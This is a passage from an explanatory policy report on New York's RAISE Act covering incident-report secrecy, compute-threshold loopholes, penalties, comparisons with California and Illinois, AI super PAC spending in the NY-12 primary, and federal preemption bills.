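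New York may be able to do something similar without a new statute. Section 1429 lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could not rewrite the four definitions, but it could plausibly require a separate report on break-ins and escapes that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to use this power, which is one of the most valuable in the law.

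### Should the reports stay secret?

Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which normally lets people request government records. The exemption for the summaries cites section 1421, although section 1422 requires them. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, because the law elsewhere requires DIGIT to keep the summaries confidential. Starting in January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

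There are good reasons for confidentiality. A useful report may describe a weakness that the developer has not fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies are also likely to write more candidly and to report doubtful cases if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read the reports.

But secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the government to tell whether the law is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held it, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the companies chose to disclose it. METR's investigation also depended on OpenAI's permission, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

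The case for keeping an incident's technical details confidential is much stronger than the case for keeping the incident itself secret. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and a similar rule for AI could require a brief public notice while keeping the full report private.

Another proposal is for states to share the reports with each other. DIGIT can already send them to "other governmental entities", which probably include agencies in other states. Sharing would help officials notice when several companies have the same problem, but it would not inform the public. New York's public-records exemption does not bind other states, so before sending a report, DIGIT would need to know how the receiving state's public-records law would treat it.

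### Capable models below the threshold

In December 2026, the computation threshold began to look badly placed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is better evidence than the outside estimates, which had typically been too high.

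The statute counts later training as well as the initial run, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes training after the initial run. The statute's count and Anthropic's therefore cover the same main stages.

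They could still differ for some models. If a company builds a new version on top of an old one, the statute appears to add the computation for both, and Anthropic may have counted differently. The statute also does not mention the computation for the larger "teacher" model in distillation. If DIGIT did not count it, a developer could keep the teacher private and sell a smaller model, trained to imitate it, that never reaches the threshold.

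Anthropic itself probably remains covered. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and "most" does not rule out some models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework and file a registration.

But many of the duties apply model by model. The law would not require Anthropic to write a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, or to report an incident if that model contributed to a disaster. Anthropic could choose to treat all its models alike, but the law was supposed to replace voluntary promises.

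The gap may matter more for other companies. Nesov estimates that recent improvements in training cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If that is right, a newcomer could use about 10^26 operations to match a model that took 3 × 10^26. Because the law applies only above 10^26 operations, the newcomer could sell that model without becoming a frontier developer.

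DIGIT cannot solve this by lowering the threshold, because the legislature wrote 10^26 into the definition and an agency implementing a statute cannot change it. DIGIT could probably issue rules on how to count computation, for example on whether a teacher model's computation belongs in the total. It can also recommend amendments in its yearly report, but the first is not due until 2028. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. In the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The findings do not address frontier models that use too little computation to count.

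### Registration and penalties

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts for the state. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes owners. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

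A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50 percent or more, and many have no such owner.

The registered companies pay DIGIT's costs in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify whether these depend on revenue, computation or the number of companies. The choice could greatly affect how much the smaller companies pay. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any fees it owes. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that must register.

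Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, depending on severity. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The law does not let private individuals sue over a violation, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence.

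By themselves, these sums are too small to deter a company with billions in revenue. A public finding that a company lied about its safety testing could cost it much more in lost customers and lawsuits.

### How California and Illinois compare

New York and California use the same computation and revenue thresholds and require the framework to cover almost the same topics. The main differences are in reporting and administration. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. California developers can set their own schedule for the summaries on internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, while New York developers need DIGIT's agreement to do so.

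| | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives them | DIGIT | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Registration and fees | Yes | No |
| Its own whistleblower protections | No | Yes |

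None of the ten sections of New York's final law contains whistleblower protections, although some summaries list them. Employees would have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. It also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

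California may soon move well ahead of both. On 18 November 2026 its government recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If California adopts these recommendations, New York will have to decide whether matching California's rules still matters as much as it did when Hochul insisted on copying them.

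### DIGIT and the attorney general

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before the law takes effect. The staff will need to understand tests for biological weapons and loss of control well enough to notice when a company's summary leaves something out.

Hochul has also talked about a rule requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model. DIGIT could probably make developers disclose whether they have one, since section 1429 covers reporting and publication. A rule forcing them to build one would have a much weaker legal basis, because nothing in the statute requires it, so Hochul would be safer asking the legislature to add the requirement.

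On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act along with other laws, including those on chatbots. The unit will not automatically see what developers send to DIGIT, because the statute only requires DIGIT to "consider" passing reports to the attorney general. The two offices will therefore need a working arrangement if James's lawyers are to learn about violations in time.

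James also has powers beyond the RAISE Act. New York's consumer-protection law long covered only deceptive business practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act, in force since February 2026, lets the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive ones as well. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under this test, the attorney general could sue a company for selling a dangerous chatbot even if the company had not lied about it.

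This partly makes up for the ban on unreasonably risky releases that Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act, although it is better suited to harm to consumers than to a stolen model or a secret internal project. The attorney general can also use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to seek a court order against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. That power might cover the small frontier developers that section 1427 leaves out, and it might allow injunctions, which section 1427 does not mention. No court has yet considered either argument.

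## The campaign against Alex Bores and the federal push to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws also campaigned outside Albany. In 2026 a super PAC worked to keep the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress, while the Trump administration and some members of Congress tried to override state AI laws. Both efforts relied on the argument that Congress, not the states, should write the rules for AI.

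### Why a super PAC picked Bores

Bores, a computer engineer who was 35 at the time of the election, once worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He left during President Trump's first term because, he said, he was concerned about the company's work on immigration enforcement. In October 2025, four months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was likely to win the seat.

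Bores promised to regulate AI in Congress as he had in Albany, and cited the RAISE Act as evidence that he could. The Nation (2026) called his AI plan "a good deal more comprehensive" than anything most members of Congress had produced.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, started in August 2025. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also donated. By July 2026 the group had raised more than $75 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

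Leading the Future argued in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was an odd charge, because Bores was running for Congress, where he could write only national rules. If the group had objected only to states making the rules, it would have had little reason to keep him out of Washington, so it must also have disliked the rules he was likely to write there. It also ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, because of the company's contracts with the immigration authorities, even though Lonsdale was one of the group's donors.

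The choice of target is puzzling for two more reasons. Newsday (2026) reported that Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. Bores's main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the law, so defeating Bores was not going to send an opponent of AI regulation to Congress.

The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an effort to keep Bores out of Congress. Molly White, an independent researcher who criticizes the technology industry, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal AI law and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Bores also accused them of this during the campaign.

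### The money on each side

Supporters of regulation had built their own network, Public First, to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. Carson told Newsday that the network had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations, so Anthropic's gift was about two-fifths of the total at that point.

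Outsiders cannot easily trace how much of Anthropic's money reached this race. Public First's arm for Democratic candidates, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About $19.5 million of that came from other Public First groups, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, compiles from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings.

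Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, before Public First's Democratic arm announced its first $450,000 for him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). Spending by his supporters soon overtook spending by his opponents.

Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against Bores through its subsidiary Think Big, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). That is more than two-fifths of what Think Big had spent for or against all candidates by 1 December. Public First's network spent roughly $13 million for him (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, spent another $3.3 million through his own super PAC. Five days before the vote, a new group called Guardrails Alliance also began advertising for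 Bores (Wimbish, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, 2026). Spending in his favor totaled $19 million, more than twice what Think Big spent against him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of President Kennedy, said in a debate that Bores was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". That was partly right, but employees of both companies donated to Bores. By early June, he had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer.

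Lasher also had a wealthy backer in Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The money went through Stand for New York PAC, whose report to the FEC (2026) shows that it had spent $8.7 million by 3 June. Nuestro PAC, which mobilizes Latino voters, spent nearly $2 million against Lasher, and voters could not learn before the election who had paid for it (Hell Gate's *Morning Spew*).

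### Did AI money decide the race?

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came third with 11%. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* reported these figures on election night, with 98% of ballot scanners counted.

Groups with ties to AI spent far more to elect Bores than to stop him, which does not fit the simplest version of the claim that AI companies bought his defeat. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three supported him. Nadler had represented the West Side for decades, so his endorsement probably counted for a lot there. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who represented much of the East Side until she lost to Nadler in 2022, after new maps combined their districts (Fortune (2026)).

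If about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the race would have been a tie, and $8 million of attacks could have moved that many. But the attacks also brought in the $19 million and made Bores much better known in a crowded field. WYSU concluded that the main effect of all the advertising was to raise his profile. Without any AI money, Bores might have lost by more, as a less familiar candidate facing Bloomberg's $10 million.

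AI may also have mattered less to voters than to donors. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 voters across the country about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Voters in this district, however, had seen far more advertising about AI than most.

City & State counted OpenAI among the night's winners. Bores told supporters that his opponents had meant to scare people but had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the Public First groups had wanted to be able to say they elected a champion of AI regulation, and could not.

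Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them. According to Rogelberg, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it wanted but not a friendlier member of Congress. It may still have frightened other candidates, but this would be difficult to detect because a politician who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of that decision.

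In September, Bores started a nonprofit called Who Decides with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million by its launch and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores does not expect to outspend Leading the Future (Gioino 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). He wants advocacy groups already trusted by Democrats to agree on a minimum agenda for AI before the 2028 election. The nonprofit will work through local organizations in 11 closely contested states.

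### Congress and the proposed moratorium

Preemption normally requires Congress to pass a statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove that provision. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill.

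There is a good case for a single national standard on frontier models. It would spare developers the patchwork of state rules they had complained about in Albany, and they could spend the money saved on paperwork on testing. A model that helps someone make a weapon also endangers people far from where the developer trained it. And the federal government knows much more about biological and nuclear weapons than any state agency.

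But the 2025 proposals would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones, which was the states' main objection. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties, including New York's Letitia James, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a ban on state AI laws. They argued that states had to be free to respond to new dangers, such as chatbots that harm children, and that a ban without federal protections would leave people exposed.

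The national-standard argument is also much weaker for most of New York's other AI laws. A rule on how a landlord or a state agency uses software does not force anyone to redesign a model for the whole country. States have long regulated insurance, housing and their own offices, and companies already cope with rules that differ from state to state.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

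On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to the money left in a federal broadband program after paying to build networks (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

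An executive order instructs federal agencies. It does not repeal state law, so a company that broke the RAISE Act could not cite the order as a defense. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days, writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

The administration can still sue, and a judge would then have to decide whether the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Government lawyers might argue that the RAISE Act regulates business in other states, but that argument would be hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of some pork based on how the pigs were raised, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The RAISE Act treats developers from New York and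 other states alike, and applies only to models with some connection to New York.

A First Amendment challenge would have a better chance. The act makes companies publish their views on catastrophic risk, and they could object that the state is forcing them to speak. Judge Rakoff rejected a similar objection to New York's pricing law because the sentence it required was factual. A company's opinion of how dangerous its model might become is less clearly factual. New York could answer that companies choose what goes in their own frameworks, and that the state may require them to disclose how they handle a danger to the public.

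Broadband Breakfast's 29 November 2026 review of the year's federal actions mentions a Justice Department lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act but none against New York. The department could sue before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just as the retailers sued over the pricing law before it took effect.

Colorado's experience should worry New York more than the legal theories do. Colorado's 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It relies mostly on notices to the public, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already been arguing about its law for two years, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. But a federal lawsuit can add to the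 pressure on a legislature even if the government might lose. New York has less to give up, because Hochul and the legislature removed the RAISE Act's strictest provisions before it took effect.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A state law is impliedly preempted when obeying it would defeat the purpose of a federal law, even though Congress never said that the federal law overrides it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

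A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and a court can disagree. The FTC's statement would also be of little use against the RAISE Act. Under the executive order, it was to address state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, and the RAISE Act does not regulate the content of a model's answers.

### The bills in Congress

The White House published its recommendations for a law on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

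Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). New Yorkers might have gained from the audits, since the RAISE Act's sponsors had dropped a yearly audit from their own bill in June 2025, but they would have risked losing the state's reporting rules and its new office. House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft almost at once. A safety group also complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

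By late November the leading bill was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), also from Obernolte and Trahan. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Two of those areas are the core of the RAISE Act. The published frameworks, the transparency reports and the 72-hour deadline would all be at risk, and DIGIT would have little left to administer. Much would depend on whether a court read "new" as sparing duties that were already law when Congress acted, or as covering any duty that the federal act does not itself impose.

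Most of New York's other AI laws would probably remain in effect. The bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, protections for minors, states' rules for their own purchases, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems. James could therefore still sue a developer under the state's general consumer-protection law, and the chatbot restrictions for minors would stand.

On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would be much better for New York, but it would be difficult to decide how to compare two laws. Suppose Congress required outside audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, but New York requires no audits. The deadline would survive if a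 court compared the laws provision by provision, but the entire RAISE Act might be overridden if the court compared them as wholes.

The floor would also give the industry much less of what it wants, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. California could go ahead with its proposals for safety standards and emergency shutdowns, which would apply on top of the federal law.

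As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted the RAISE Act. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely to pass there. In practice, any bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Lasher, who won the general election in November, takes his seat on 3 January, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. He may have to vote on whether to preempt the law, which he co-sponsored.
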